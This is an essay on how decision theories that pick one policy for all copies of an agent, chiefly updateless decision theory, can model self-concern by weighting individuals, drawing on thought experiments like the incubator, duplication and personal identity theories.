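# Weighting Particular Individuals in Decision Theories That Choose One Policy for All Copies of an Agent

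## One policy for all copies, and preferences that mention "me"

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options. On the standard account, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent gives each possible outcome a number (its utility) that measures how much the agent wants it, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. A bet that costs £4 and pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected utility of ½ × 6 + ½ × (−4) = 1 for someone who values money pound for pound, so that person should accept it.

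Economists and philosophers built this account for one agent making one choice. More recent work deals with agents that have copies, which are instances of an agent that run the same decision procedure, in one world or in different possible worlds. An ordinary example is a program running on two machines, though philosophers also imagine a machine that duplicates people. Updateless decision theory (UDT), the main theory in this line of work, selects a single policy, a rule that fixes what to do for each input the agent might receive. It ranks policies by what happens to all the copies in all the possible worlds.

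The utility function in UDT takes whole worlds as its input. Most people care especially about themselves, but a complete description of a world does not identify anyone as "me". One way to include self-concern is to multiply each individual's welfare in the utility function by a weight assigned to that individual or kind of individual. It is not obvious which weights, if any, reproduce people's concern for themselves.

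### Identical agents and linked decisions

The prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without communicating, shows why copies need separate treatment. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers the game between two identical deterministic agents that know they are identical. In the table, the agent's own payoff comes first.

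| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, evaluates an act by its effects. Neither player's move causes the other's, so a causal decision theorist treats the other player's move as fixed and assigns some probability *p* to that player cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so defecting is better whatever *p* is.

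But two of the four cells cannot occur. The players run the same procedure on the same information, so either both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each. An agent that takes this into account cooperates. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017) calls such a restriction on two agents' joint decisions a linking, and the decisions it restricts linked decisions. Cooperating can still be better when the link is imperfect. If the opponent makes the same move 90% of the time and the opposite move otherwise, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 on average, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

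Many decision theorists still think defection is rational here, because it gives the agent a better outcome whichever move the opponent makes. Soares and Fallenstein grant that somebody who can reprogram one of the agents after the copying should make it defect, as causal decision theory advises. But somebody writing the program that both agents will run should make it cooperate. In UDT, the agent chooses from the standpoint of the person writing the shared program.

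An agent in this game that cares only about its own payoff still cooperates with its twin, because it gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Linkage limits which combinations of acts are possible, whereas concern for others is part of an agent's utility function. The two are easy to confuse because either can lead copies to treat each other well.

### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) set out the theory by asking the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm. The agent is a program, S, which receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns a string Y. A possible world is also a program, and it calls S as a subroutine whenever the agent or one of its copies makes a decision. If S returns Y on input X, every call with that input returns Y, in every world. The consequences of choosing Y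 are the differences it makes to how all these programs run, including programs that never call S itself but call something logically equivalent, such as a predictor's exact model of the agent.

S contains a list of the worlds it cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U over their combined histories, ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩. For each possible output Y, S forms a probability distribution P_Y over those combined histories, and it returns the output that maximises

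Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩).

If what the agent wants in one world does not depend on what happens in another, this separates into two more familiar parts, a probability for each world and a utility for each world's history. Dai left two large problems open. One is how S should form probabilities about mathematical facts, such as what some program outputs. The other is how to translate a person's preferences into preferences about the running of programs, which is difficult when those preferences are selfish.

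S is called "updateless" because it does not update its probabilities on what it observes. In counterfactual mugging, an agent with $100 faces a fair coin and a reliable predictor, Omega. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. If the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on this sets the probability of the tails world to zero and keeps its money. S still gives both worlds their original probabilities. It therefore pays, because if Omega predicts perfectly, a policy of paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

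Evidence still matters, because S can return different outputs for different inputs. Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the program must state the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The best output after any history of draws is the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would give the same numbers.

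In the 2009 version S optimises its output for the one input it has received. That can fail when the best answer to one input depends on the answer to another. Suppose that two copies know themselves as number 1 and number 2, and that they win a prize only by giving different answers. Neither answer is better for number 1 until something settles what number 2 will do. Dai amended the theory in 2010 so that S chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs and then follows it. Benja Fallenstein (2014), in *SUDT*, states a stripped-down version of this policy form. A problem consists of a set of worlds *w* with probabilities P(*w*), a set of situations in which the agent might have to act, the actions open to it in each, and a function *o*(*w*, π) that gives the outcome in world *w* if the agent follows policy π. The agent picks the policy with the highest value of

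Σ P(*w*) × *u*(*o*(*w*, π)).

Functional decision theory (FDT), a variant of UDT from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and evaluates it by everything that depends on that output. Armstrong presents anthropic decision theory (ADT) as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT. It is for agents who reason from the fact that they exist. These agents adopt any linking between their decisions that comes true if all of them believe it, and they maximise expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of worlds.

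### Preferences stated with a pronoun

Identical agents can want different things if they have indexical preferences, which are preferences stated with "I", "here" or "now". What such a preference favours depends on who holds it, where and when. Armstrong's example is a pair of nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. If their countries go to war, each hopes the other's country loses. If each belief were stated with the country's name instead of "my", the two would no longer be identical.

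Philosophers have found the same phenomenon in belief. *Self-Locating Beliefs* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) opens with an example from John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Perry argued that no description of the shopper, not even the name "John Perry", could replace the "I" and still explain what he did, because a man who had forgotten his own name might believe that John Perry was making a mess and keep looking for the shopper.

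David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) takes the point further with a story of two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and no further fact about the world would help, because they both already know every such fact.

An uncentred world is a complete history with nobody in it marked as "me". A centred world adds a pointer to one individual at one time, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a triple of a world, a time and an individual. The gods know exactly which uncentred world they are in, but they cannot tell which of two centred worlds they occupy.

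Desires have the same structure. If A wants to lead and B wants to follow, both are happy with exactly the worlds in which A leads and B follows. They rank uncentred worlds the same way but want different things for themselves. The nationalists want the same thing for themselves, that their own side should win, and so rank uncentred worlds in opposite ways. Knowing how people rank uncentred worlds therefore does not by itself tell us what they want for themselves, or vice versa.

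Lewis also describes a case close to that of a copy. Lingens, an amnesiac borrowed from Perry, is lost in a library and wants to get out. Some worlds contain several lost people who fit everything Lingens knows about himself, and only some of them get out. Asked whether he wants to live in such a world, Lingens can only answer that he wants to live there as one of the people who get out. His desire concerns his position in the world, and Lewis concludes that the objects of desire in general should be properties a person wants to have, rather than sets of worlds a person wants to be actual.

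Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that this misdescribes many desires, because people also rank outcomes in which they do not exist. For example, a person might prefer that their parents would have been happy even if that person had never been born. A centred world needs somebody at its centre, but the person with this desire does not exist in the world where they were never born. The objection matters for copies because whether a given copy exists can depend on a coin toss.

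### Why "me" drops out

Two selfish copies of an agent both want the same bar of chocolate. Copy 1 gets it in world *w*₁, copy 2 gets it in world *w*₂, and the worlds are otherwise the same. Each copy prefers the world in which it gets the bar.

Now try to write down a utility function for the program that both of them run. If it is a function *u*(*w*) of uncentred worlds, copy 1's preference requires *u*(*w*₁) > *u*(*w*₂) and copy 2's requires *u*(*w*₂) > *u*(*w*₁). No function satisfies both. A function *u*(*w*, *i*) of centred worlds, where *i* is the individual at the centre, has no such difficulty:

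| | Copy 1 at the centre | Copy 2 at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| ***w*₁: copy 1 gets the bar** | 1 | 0 |
| ***w*₂: copy 2 gets the bar** | 0 | 1 |

The copies share this whole table, but each reads a different column, just as the nationalists share a slogan but each fill in a different country.

UDT has only the single-column kind of function. Dai noted in a comment on Fallenstein's essay that two copies of a UDT agent agree about how much copy 1 matters relative to copy 2, whereas each copy of a typical selfish human cares more about itself. In a 2023 list of open problems, Dai wrote that UDT "solves" the problem of indexical values "by implicitly assuming (via the type signature of its utility function)" that the agent has none, although humans seem to have them. A function's type signature specifies the kinds of input and output it has. Here the input is a history of the world, with no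 second input for the individual whose history it is.

Fallenstein, replying to another reader, held that an agent's values are part of the definition of the problem and that a decision theory should not constrain them. That is right about the content of *u*, since UDT works equally well for an agent that wants chocolate, paperclips or the end of the world. But the form of *u* also limits what an agent can value, and it rules out a preference that seems ordinary to the agent who has it.

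The constraint is narrower than it may seem, however. Nothing in UDT forces an agent to value all copies equally. Let *v*₁(*w*) and *v*₂(*w*) be the welfare of the two copies in world *w*, and let

*u*(*w*) = *a* × *v*₁(*w*) + *b* × *v*₂(*w*).

This is a function of uncentred worlds for any weights *a* and *b*, including very unequal ones. UDT rules out weights that change according to who is doing the calculation.

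Suppose each bar of chocolate adds one unit of welfare, and copy 1, knowing that it is copy 1, can either keep one bar or give it up so that copy 2 receives three. If copy 1's welfare has weight *a* and copy 2's has weight *b*, keeping the bar is worth *a* and giving it up is worth 3*b*. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, copy 1 keeps the bar, as a selfish agent would. But when copy 2 faces the same choice, keeping the bar is worth 1 and giving it up is worth 12, so copy 2 gives it up, because the weights make both copies favour copy 1. Selfish copies would both keep their bars. Fixed weights could produce that result only if *a* were greater than 3*b* and *b* were greater than 3*a*, which is impossible for positive numbers.

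The example works only because each copy knows its number. Copies that receive identical inputs must act alike, even if their preferences conflict. Suppose both face the same offer at the same moment, in identical rooms with no numbers on the doors. Either both keep their bars and have one each, or both give them up and have three each. An agent that cares only about itself gives up its bar, and so does an agent that cares about both copies equally. Once the copies learn their numbers, the selfish ones want different outcomes, which is also why such preferences tend not to last. Dai (2011) points out in *Where do selfish values come from?* that an agent whose utility function follows its own perceptions is not reflectively consistent, meaning that it would choose to replace its own values or decision procedure.

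### The incubator

The incubator, a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a standard test case for these questions. In a world with no people, a machine tosses a fair coin. It creates one person if the coin lands heads, and two people in separate and identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person knows how the machine works but not how the coin landed or whether anyone else exists.

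The incubator problem resembles the better-known Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using a drug to make her forget the earlier waking. Armstrong treats the two as variants of one problem. Sleeping Beauty exists before the experiment and can plan for all her wakings, but the incubator problem has no earlier person to make a plan. A UDT agent does not need such a person, because it evaluates policies ex ante, that is, from before any copy knows which copy it is or how chance events turned out, even if nobody was alive then.

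To turn the story into a decision, suppose that each person can buy a ticket for £*x* that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Everyone values money in proportion to its amount. Armstrong adds that the seller should be an unconscious machine whose profits and losses go to nobody, because a thorough altruist would otherwise have to count the seller's gains and losses too.

Described in UDT's terms, the heads world calls S once and the tails world calls it twice with the same input. A policy is therefore just an answer to the question of whether to buy at *x*, and buying has these results:

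| Coin | Probability | Result of the policy "buy at *x*" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | ½ | One person loses *x* |
| Tails | ½ | Two people gain 1 − *x* each |

Philosophers mostly approach the ticket by asking how probable tails is for someone who has just woken up in one of the rooms, and they give two main answers.

Under the self-sampling assumption, a person gives each world its ordinary probability and then reasons as if chosen at random from the people who exist in that world. Heads keeps its probability of ½, and the ½ for tails is split equally between its two rooms, ¼ for each. A ticket that pays £1 with probability ½ is worth £0.50. People who accept this are called halfers.

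Under the self-indication assumption, a person reasons as if chosen at random from all the people who might exist. That person could be in the only room if the coin lands heads, or in either of two rooms if it lands tails. Heads and tails each have probability ½, so the three possible rooms get equal weight, 1/3 each. Tails then has probability 2/3, and the ticket is worth 2/3. People who accept this are called thirders because they give heads a probability of 1/3.

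Repeating the experiment does not decide between them, because the dispute is over whether to count runs or people. In a thousand runs of the incubator, about 500 land heads and create 500 people in total, and about 500 land tails and create 1,000. Tails therefore comes up in about half of the runs, but about two thirds of the people live in tails worlds.

The price a buyer will pay depends on both the probability they assign to tails and whether they count the purchase of a copy they know will make the same choice. Armstrong observes that an evidential decision theorist, who treats an act as evidence of what similar agents will do, generally acts the same way under the self-sampling assumption as a causal decision theorist does under the self-indication assumption, because counting a second ticket on tails has the same effect as thinking tails twice as likely. Someone who pays up to 2/3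 may therefore accept either assumption.

For this reason Armstrong drops the anthropic probabilities and uses only the ordinary ones, ½ for heads and ½ for tails, which everyone accepts. Betting at halfer odds then just means buying at any price below 1/2, and betting at thirder odds means buying at any price below 2/3. How an agent bets depends on how its utility function weighs a loss of *x* to one person against a gain of 1 − *x* to each of two people. Agents that add the gains, average them or count only one of the two people may accept different prices.

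## Weighting people by a description of who they are

A utility function over uncentred worlds has no place for "me", but it can refer to people who fit a description. An obvious repair is to put such a description, or type, where the pronoun would have gone, and to let each individual's weight depend on it:

*U*(*w*) = Σ *a*(type of *i*) × *v*ᵢ(*w*).

The sum runs over all individuals *i* in world *w*, *v*ᵢ(*w*) is the welfare of *i* in that world, and *a* assigns a weight to each type. For example, an agent that wants to look after a particular cellist from Leeds could give cellists from Leeds a weight of 10 and everyone else a weight of 1. The weights do not depend on who does the calculation, so UDT can use this function.

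*A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* uses a similar sum to model ordinary people. The utility of person *i* is Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, where *x*ⱼ is the welfare of person *j* and *w*ᵢⱼ measures how much *i* cares about *j*. Everyone gives their own welfare a weight of 1. The weight on everyone else's welfare is 0 for an egoist and 1 for a complete altruist. A devoted mother might give ½ to her partner and to each of her children, and 1/10,000 to each stranger, which makes her just willing to die to save 10,000 strangers.

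These weights form a table with one row for each person who does the caring. Copies that share a UDT utility function share a row, which rules out some conflicts. One such conflict arises when two parents each give up 9 units of welfare to buy their child one toy worth 10. If each parent counts the child's welfare fully and ignores the other parent's, each sees a gain of 1, although the family loses 8. Two copies with the same row could not both approve a purchase by ignoring each other's costs, because they would count the same costs.

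Linked decisions can also make a much smaller weight enough to justify helping others. In another example from *A gentle primer on caring*, each of ten million rich people could give $100 to a different poor person, whom the money would help 100 times as much as it would help the donor. Suppose one of the rich people assigns everybody else the same small weight. Donating privately is worthwhile to that person only if the weight is above 1/100. A law that makes all ten million donate is worthwhile if the weight is above about one in a billion, because the person still pays only once but the law helps ten million people. The same arithmetic applies to an agent whose decision is linked to ten million others.

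There is also a mechanical way to turn a centred utility function *u*(*w*, *i*) into an uncentred one. It comes from an online discussion of the Bomb problem, in which an agent that sees a bomb may exist only in a predictor's simulation. One participant proposed adding up the centred function over every position *i* that the pointer could occupy:

*u*′(*w*) = Σ *u*(*w*, *i*).

For the two selfish copies and the bar of chocolate, *u*′ is 1 + 0 in one world and 0 + 1 in the other, so it is the same whichever copy gets the bar. If *u*(*w*, *i*) is the welfare of *i*, then *u*′ is the weighted sum that gives weight 1 to everyone who might be the agent and 0 to everyone else.

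The weights within a world stay equal if the agent also cares a little about the others. If it gives each of them a weight of *c* in a world with *n* possible positions, each individual's welfare enters *u*′ once at full weight and *n* − 1 times at weight *c*, for a total weight of 1 + *c*(*n* − 1). With *c* = 0.1, that is 1.1 in a world of two and 2 in a world of eleven. The conversion can therefore favour people in worlds with more positions.

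A selfish agent has some reason to accept the conversion. If it thinks it is equally likely to be in any of *n* positions, its expected utility in world *w* is *u*′(*w*)/*n*, so when *n* is fixed, maximising *u*′ also maximises its expected utility. The participant who proposed the conversion expected problems in messier worlds, where an agent may be unable to write a utility function that distinguishes two individuals even though they are about to make different decisions.

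### Copying the people who count

With unequal weights, the number of people who fit each type matters. Suppose an agent gives people of type T a weight of 10 and everyone else a weight of 1. Tess is of type T and Owen is not. Given a choice between 1 unit of welfare for Tess and 5 units for Owen, the agent favours Tess by 10 to 5. It would favour Owen only if he received more than 10 units.

Now a machine makes three more copies of Tess. If weights add up, each of the four has a weight of 10, and the type has 40 in total. If the type's total is fixed at 10, each of the four has a weight of 2.5.

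| | One Tess | Four, weights add up | Four, total fixed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 unit for one Tess** | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| **1 unit for every Tess** | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| **5 units for Owen** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When weights add up, copying Tess leaves the original's weight unchanged and increases the total weight of her type. A benefit of one unit to each of the four Tesses now outweighs anything up to 40 units for Owen. The agent also has a reason to create more Tesses. A new Tess with 3 units of welfare adds 30 to *U*, so the agent would take up to 30 units from Owen to create her.

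Fixing the total removes that incentive, but it cuts each Tess's weight by three quarters. Owen now wins the original choice by 5 to 2.5, so the copying benefits him instead, at least in choices that affect one Tess at a time. This is hard to accept if the other three live in another galaxy and nobody nearby will ever meet them, because merely learning that they exist would reduce Tess's claim against her neighbour.

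It also matters which total the agent fixes. Before the copying, everyone's weights added up to 11. Scaling the new weights back to 11 gives each Tess about 2.68 and Owen about 0.27, which is still a ratio of ten to one. Within that world, the agent therefore makes the same choices as it would without scaling, and the Tesses keep the advantage of their numbers. The agent can remove that advantage only by limiting the total weight of Tess's type.

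### From "human" to "exactly these memories"

How closely *U* approximates self-concern depends on how narrowly it defines types of people. If the type is "human", everyone counts the same. The type "human with exactly these memories" normally fits one person, so an agent that gives that type a large weight behaves much like an egoist.

However, very fine types exclude an agent's own future self. Nobody will have exactly these memories tomorrow, because the person who has them today will have gained some and lost others. An agent that took the description literally would not give its own future any special weight. It would need a looser type, such as anyone who remembers most of what this person remembers, or anyone whose memories descend from this person's. Fine types also exclude counterfactual selves. If the memories include seeing the coin land heads, nobody in the tails world fits, so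 an agent that gives no weight to anyone outside the type would keep its $100 in counterfactual mugging.

Exact duplicates raise a different difficulty, because any description of their bodies, brains, memories or characters fits both of them or neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a machine that scans whoever steps into its "in" box and builds a perfect duplicate in its "out" box. Two people wake up in boxes that look the same, and each remembers stepping in. They differ only in where they are and in their causal history, since only one of the bodies existed yesterday.

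A type can include a person's location or history, but neither person knows which one they are, so they still have to act alike. Suppose the person in the "in" box has a weight of 10 and the duplicate in the "out" box has a weight of 1. Each can send 1 unit of welfare to the "in" box or 5 units to the "out" box. The weighted values are 10 and 5, so both choose the "in" box, even though the duplicate would be better off if both chose the "out" box. A selfish agent that thought itself equally likely to be in either box would expect an average of ½ from choosing the "in" box and 2½ from choosing the "out" box, so it would choose the "out" box. Weights based on history make both people favour the original.

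Numbering the copies does not help either, because types still produce fixed weights. As the chocolate example showed, no fixed weights make each numbered copy favour itself.

### People who fit the description in a very large universe

If the universe is large enough, even a very detailed description will fit many people. Suppose there are *N* Tesses, each living beside an Owen, and all of them face the original choice. If weights add up, a policy of favouring Tess is worth 10*N* and favouring Owen is worth 5*N*, so the size of the universe doesn't affect the choice. If Tess's type has a fixed total of 10 but the Owens' weights add up, favouring Tess is worth 10 and favouring Owen is still worth 5*N*. The agent is then indifferent when *N* is 2 and favours Owen when *N* is 3 or more. An agent that limits one type's total therefore needs to limit the others too. If *N* is infinite and weights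 add up, both policies have infinite value and the formula cannot rank them.

An agent also has to recognise people in worlds whose physics it does not know. Vanessa Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* treats a possible universe as an infinite string of zeros and ones, and takes probabilities from the Solomonoff measure, which favours strings that short programs can produce. Kosoy's first example is an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent wants gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. So that the agent can look for gliders in any universe, Kosoy fixes a way of reading binary strings as histories of the grid, including histories that break the rules. The utility function then counts gliders wherever the rules hold. A different way of reading the strings would change expected utilities only by a bounded factor.

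For human preferences, Kosoy replaces the Game of Life with an "innate" model of the world that people inherit or acquire in early childhood. This model consists mostly of humans, their emotions and their interactions. The resulting agent cares about anything that a short program can decode into one of the model's concepts, including biological humans and emulations of human brains. It gives more weight to things that shorter programs can decode. In the usual version of the measure, each extra bit halves the weight, so a person whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

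Weighting people by description makes a person's weight depend on how easy they are to locate. Kosoy defends a penalty for remote places by arguing that Boltzmann brains, which random motion briefly assembles in a vast universe, would otherwise dominate the agent's utility. Dai doubted in the comments that this was the right penalty, because some enormous numbers have very short definitions, and it is unclear why anyone should care more about a moment that many seconds after the universe began than about other moments of a similar age. Dai suggested that complexity may only limit how much a finite being can care about part of the world, without settling how much it should care. Kosoy replied that one could think of each universe as running inside many others, with the easily located parts running more often. Dai asked how we could know that reality is like this.

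Another commenter questioned whether the method would find people at all, because humans, like gliders in the Game of Life, are high-level patterns, while the shortest description of a universe is probably its physics. The method would therefore depend mostly on the program that recognises people in the physics, and a badly designed program might find a Game of Life history in random noise.

Weighting people by social distance also keeps the total weight finite. Suppose each step outward through a network of acquaintances includes at most 100 times as many people as the step before, and each person gets 1/200 as much weight. Each step then adds at most half as much weight as the one before. If the person at the centre has a weight of 1, the total is at most 2, even if the network never ends. But the agent still needs a way to identify the person at the centre.

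### Whether people could carry such a description

A programmer could create an agent whose utility function contains a detailed description of that agent. *Where do selfish values come from?* lists this as one of three ways to design a selfish agent, and the only reflectively consistent one. But Dai thinks it cannot explain human selfishness, because "we are not born with detailed descriptions of ourselves embedded in our brains".

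One commenter replied that people do not need a detailed description of the person whose welfare matters, because it is enough to point to whoever houses the preference. The commenter compared this pointer to a file offset, a number that tells a computer where in its storage to find some data. The number does not describe the data, but it keeps referring to the same data as long as it stays on the same computer, even if somebody moves the machine. The commenter added that a past state of someone's brain can also serve as a description of that person, and that people can learn about that state in as much detail as they need from memory and from accounts of their own behaviour.

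A pointer also works when people are mistaken about themselves. If someone has false memories, their description of themselves might fit nobody or fit somebody else, but a pointer to whoever has the preference would still pick out the right person.

Such a pointer is a good answer to how a brain could represent self-concern, but it does not give UDT the fixed type it needs. If a machine copies a person, each copy's pointer refers to that copy, as the word "me" would, just as a file offset refers to different data when somebody copies it to a computer with different files. The pointer can supply a fixed type only if the agent follows it once, before any copying, and stores a description of whoever it finds. A separate agent built to look after a particular person could avoid this problem. As the same commenter noted, it can have a stable utility function over worlds because it is not that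 person.

Another commenter offered an evolutionary explanation. If agents begin with random preferences and can affect one another's chances of survival, most survivors will favour themselves. Dai accepted that if people are selfish, evolution made them so, but was asking what kind of decision procedure it had given them.

### Theories of personal identity as rules for weights

Even if the agent knows who counts now, it still needs to know which past, future or duplicate individuals count. Theories of personal identity, which try to explain what makes a past or future individual the same person as the agent, can serve as rules for this. Each gives a high weight to whoever qualifies as the same person under it.

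On bodily views, you are whoever has your body or is the same living organism as you. On psychological views, you are whoever inherits your mental life. Two individuals are psychologically connected if the later one's mental states depend in large part, and in the right way, on the earlier one's. They are psychologically continuous if a chain of such connections joins them. Many philosophers add a non-branching condition, under which a continuous individual is you only if nobody else is continuous with you at that time. In Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, you are whoever continues you most closely, provided they continue you closely enough and nobody else does so equally closely.

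Derek Parfit thought that identity was the wrong thing to care about. In *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982), he assumes without argument that the fact of identity consists only in other facts. He argues that if so, "Classical Prudence", which requires people to care equally about all parts of their own future, is indefensible. On his view, a person can reasonably care more about future selves to whom they are more strongly connected, so the weights come in degrees.

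| Rule for weights | Who counts if a machine copies you and leaves you unharmed |
|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | Only the original |
| Psychological continuity | Both, if copying by machine preserves continuity |
| Psychological continuity without branching | Neither, on the same condition |
| Closest continuer | Whoever is closer, or neither if they tie |
| Degree of connectedness | Both, by an amount that can fall over time |

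The choice of rule affects what a selfish person should do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surgeons are about to put your brain into another person's head. The patient who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless you or the other person pays a large sum in advance. Suppose you are both selfish. The other person should pay if weight follows the body, and you should pay if it follows psychology.

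The non-branching rule gives especially odd advice. If surgeons transplant the two halves of your brain into two empty heads, and each recipient has 10 units of welfare, neither recipient counts because there are two, so the total is 0. If the surgeons destroy one half, the remaining recipient counts and the total is 10, so the rule implies that you should want them to destroy it. The closest-continuer rule has a similar problem. If one successor keeps 90% of your memories and another keeps 89%, the first gets all the weight, and a small change in either percentage could shift all of it to the second.

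Philosophers also dispute how connectedness applies to copies. In one of Parfit's cases, a machine scans him and builds a replica on Mars, but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He talks to his replica, who promises to finish his book and care for his family. Parfit holds that his prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, disagrees because the two men merely resemble each other. Neither can inherit traces of the other's experiences, so neither can think of the other as "I" as people do with their own past selves. Velleman compares memories to photographs, which remain photographs of the same thing even when copying distorts them. If weight follows these causal links, the man should give weight to both successors before the scan, but afterwards the man on Earth should not give his replica the same weight.

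Armstrong goes further and argues that questions of identity depend entirely on the agent's values. Each theory of identity corresponds to a utility function under which the agent cares about another individual if and only if the two share an identity. Ordinary selfishness only partly describes such a function, because it covers only worlds in which a person has a single line of gradually changing future selves. The theories extend it differently to worlds with copies, and Armstrong sees no point in arguing over which extension is correct.

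This does remove some puzzles. Suppose a student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer, she remembers paying it. In old age, she remembers being a lawyer but has forgotten her youth. If memory determined identity, the lawyer would be the same person as both the student and the old woman, but the student and the old woman would be different people, which is impossible. There is no contradiction if the student cares about all three while the old woman cares only about herself and the lawyer. Armstrong takes a similar approach to punishing criminals who have lost their memories. If people care whether their future selves go to prison, punishing those selves can deter crime even if they don't remember committing it.

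In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller survey related views from academic philosophy. On these "conative" accounts, whether two individuals are the same person depends in some way on desires, behaviour or conventions, but identity is still a real relation.

One reader objected that agreement about ordinary cases does not show that every extension is equally good. People who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds may disagree about whether a penguin is one, but there may still be a best answer. Other philosophers think the explanation runs in the opposite direction from Armstrong's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that the fact that a future person is you is itself a reason to care about that person, in which case identity explains the weights. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, likewise argues that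 Nozick's theory is metaphysical and does not reduce persons to a practical notion.

The weighted sum also depends on how many individuals there are. David Lewis argued that someone who will later divide in two is already two people, who share a body until the division. On this view, an agent that adds up welfare person by person would count the years before the division twice.

Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, supports part of Armstrong's position with a different argument. On almost any account, whether someone survives division depends on facts outside that person, such as what happens to the other half of the brain. Kowalczyk argues that nothing of moral importance could depend on such facts, so identity is morally unimportant, although other relations between stages of people's lives might still matter. This counts against the non-branching and closest-continuer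 rules but not against weighting by connectedness. Armstrong is right that an agent can adopt any of these rules as a consistent set of values, but the agent may still have better reason to adopt one than another.

### Weights on past and future selves

A person whose values change faces a similar problem without any copying. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group on whose behalf the present self decides. The value of an act is

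Σ P(*s*) × Σ αₛ,ᵢ × *U*ₛ,ᵢ,

where P(*s*) is the present self's probability for state *s*, *U*ₛ,ᵢ is the utility that the self at time *i* assigns to the act's outcome in that state, and αₛ,ᵢ is that self's weight. The weights in each state add up to 1. This differs from the earlier formula in that the weights apply to each self's values, and not just to its welfare.

One of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, is choosing between conservation work and the police. She currently prefers conservation, but police work would change her values so that she came to like it. Suppose, for illustration, that conservation is worth 8 to her both now and later, while police work is worth 4 to her present self and 9 to her future self. If her present self has weight α and her future self has weight 1 − α, police work is worth 4α + 9(1 − α), or 9 − 5α, so she should join the police only if α is below 1/5.

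Pettigrew finds few constraints on these weights, and regards those he does find as closer to moral requirements than rational ones. He rejects the philosopher Richard Brandt's view that past desires should count for nothing. Another of his characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician but now wants to study physics. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practise and study, and she could not have won her university place without those sacrifices. Pettigrew argues that she may give their wishes some weight, and that she is obliged to if they made the sacrifices without expecting anything in return.

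Pettigrew defends Parfit's idea that the weight people give a future self can depend on how connected it is to their present self, for example through memories. Arif Ahmed objects that this makes people change their minds in predictable ways. Many memories fade within an hour, but few of those that last a year disappear in the following hour. Suppose a person gives a weight of 0.9 to their self a minute from now and 0.5 to their self an hour from now, but 0.2 and 0.199 to their selves a year after each of those times. Offered one block of chocolate after a minute or one and a half after an hour, this person takes the single block, because its weighted value is 0.9, compared with 0.75 for the larger amount. If both offers are a year further away, the person prefers to wait for the larger amount, by about 0.3 to 0.2, but will switch to the single block once the year has passed.

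A trader could exploit this by charging the person to make one choice and charging again to undo it. Pettigrew accepts that such people are exploitable but denies that they are irrational. They may never meet the trader, and no other preferences would serve them better in every situation they might face. There is also no neutral standpoint for judging the result, because the earlier and later selves disagree about what counts as doing well.

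People could avoid the reversals by giving all their selves equal weight at all times. Pettigrew does not think rationality requires this, because it would alienate people from their decisions. They would have to care as much about the values of someone fifty years away, with whom they may share few memories or beliefs, as about their present values. But a UDT agent that chooses one policy for its whole life needs a single set of weights for all its selves that does not change as time passes, though the weights need not be equal.

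## Adding or averaging over the people who count

An agent's price for the incubator ticket depends on the total weight it gives to the buyers in each world.

### A general formula for the price

The ticket costs £*x* and pays £1 on tails. Let *p*ₜ and *p*ₕ be the ordinary probabilities of tails and heads, and let *W*ₜ and *W*ₕ be the total weight of all the ticket-buyers in the tails world and the heads world. On tails every buyer gains 1 − *x*, which adds *W*ₜ(1 − *x*) to the agent's utility. On heads every buyer loses *x*, which subtracts *W*ₕ*x*. The policy of buying therefore has an expected value of

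*p*ₜ*W*ₜ(1 − *x*) − *p*ₕ*W*ₕ*x*.

This is zero at the break-even price,

*x* = *p*ₜ*W*ₜ / (*p*ₜ*W*ₜ + *p*ₕ*W*ₕ).

The agent should buy at any lower price and refuse at any higher one.

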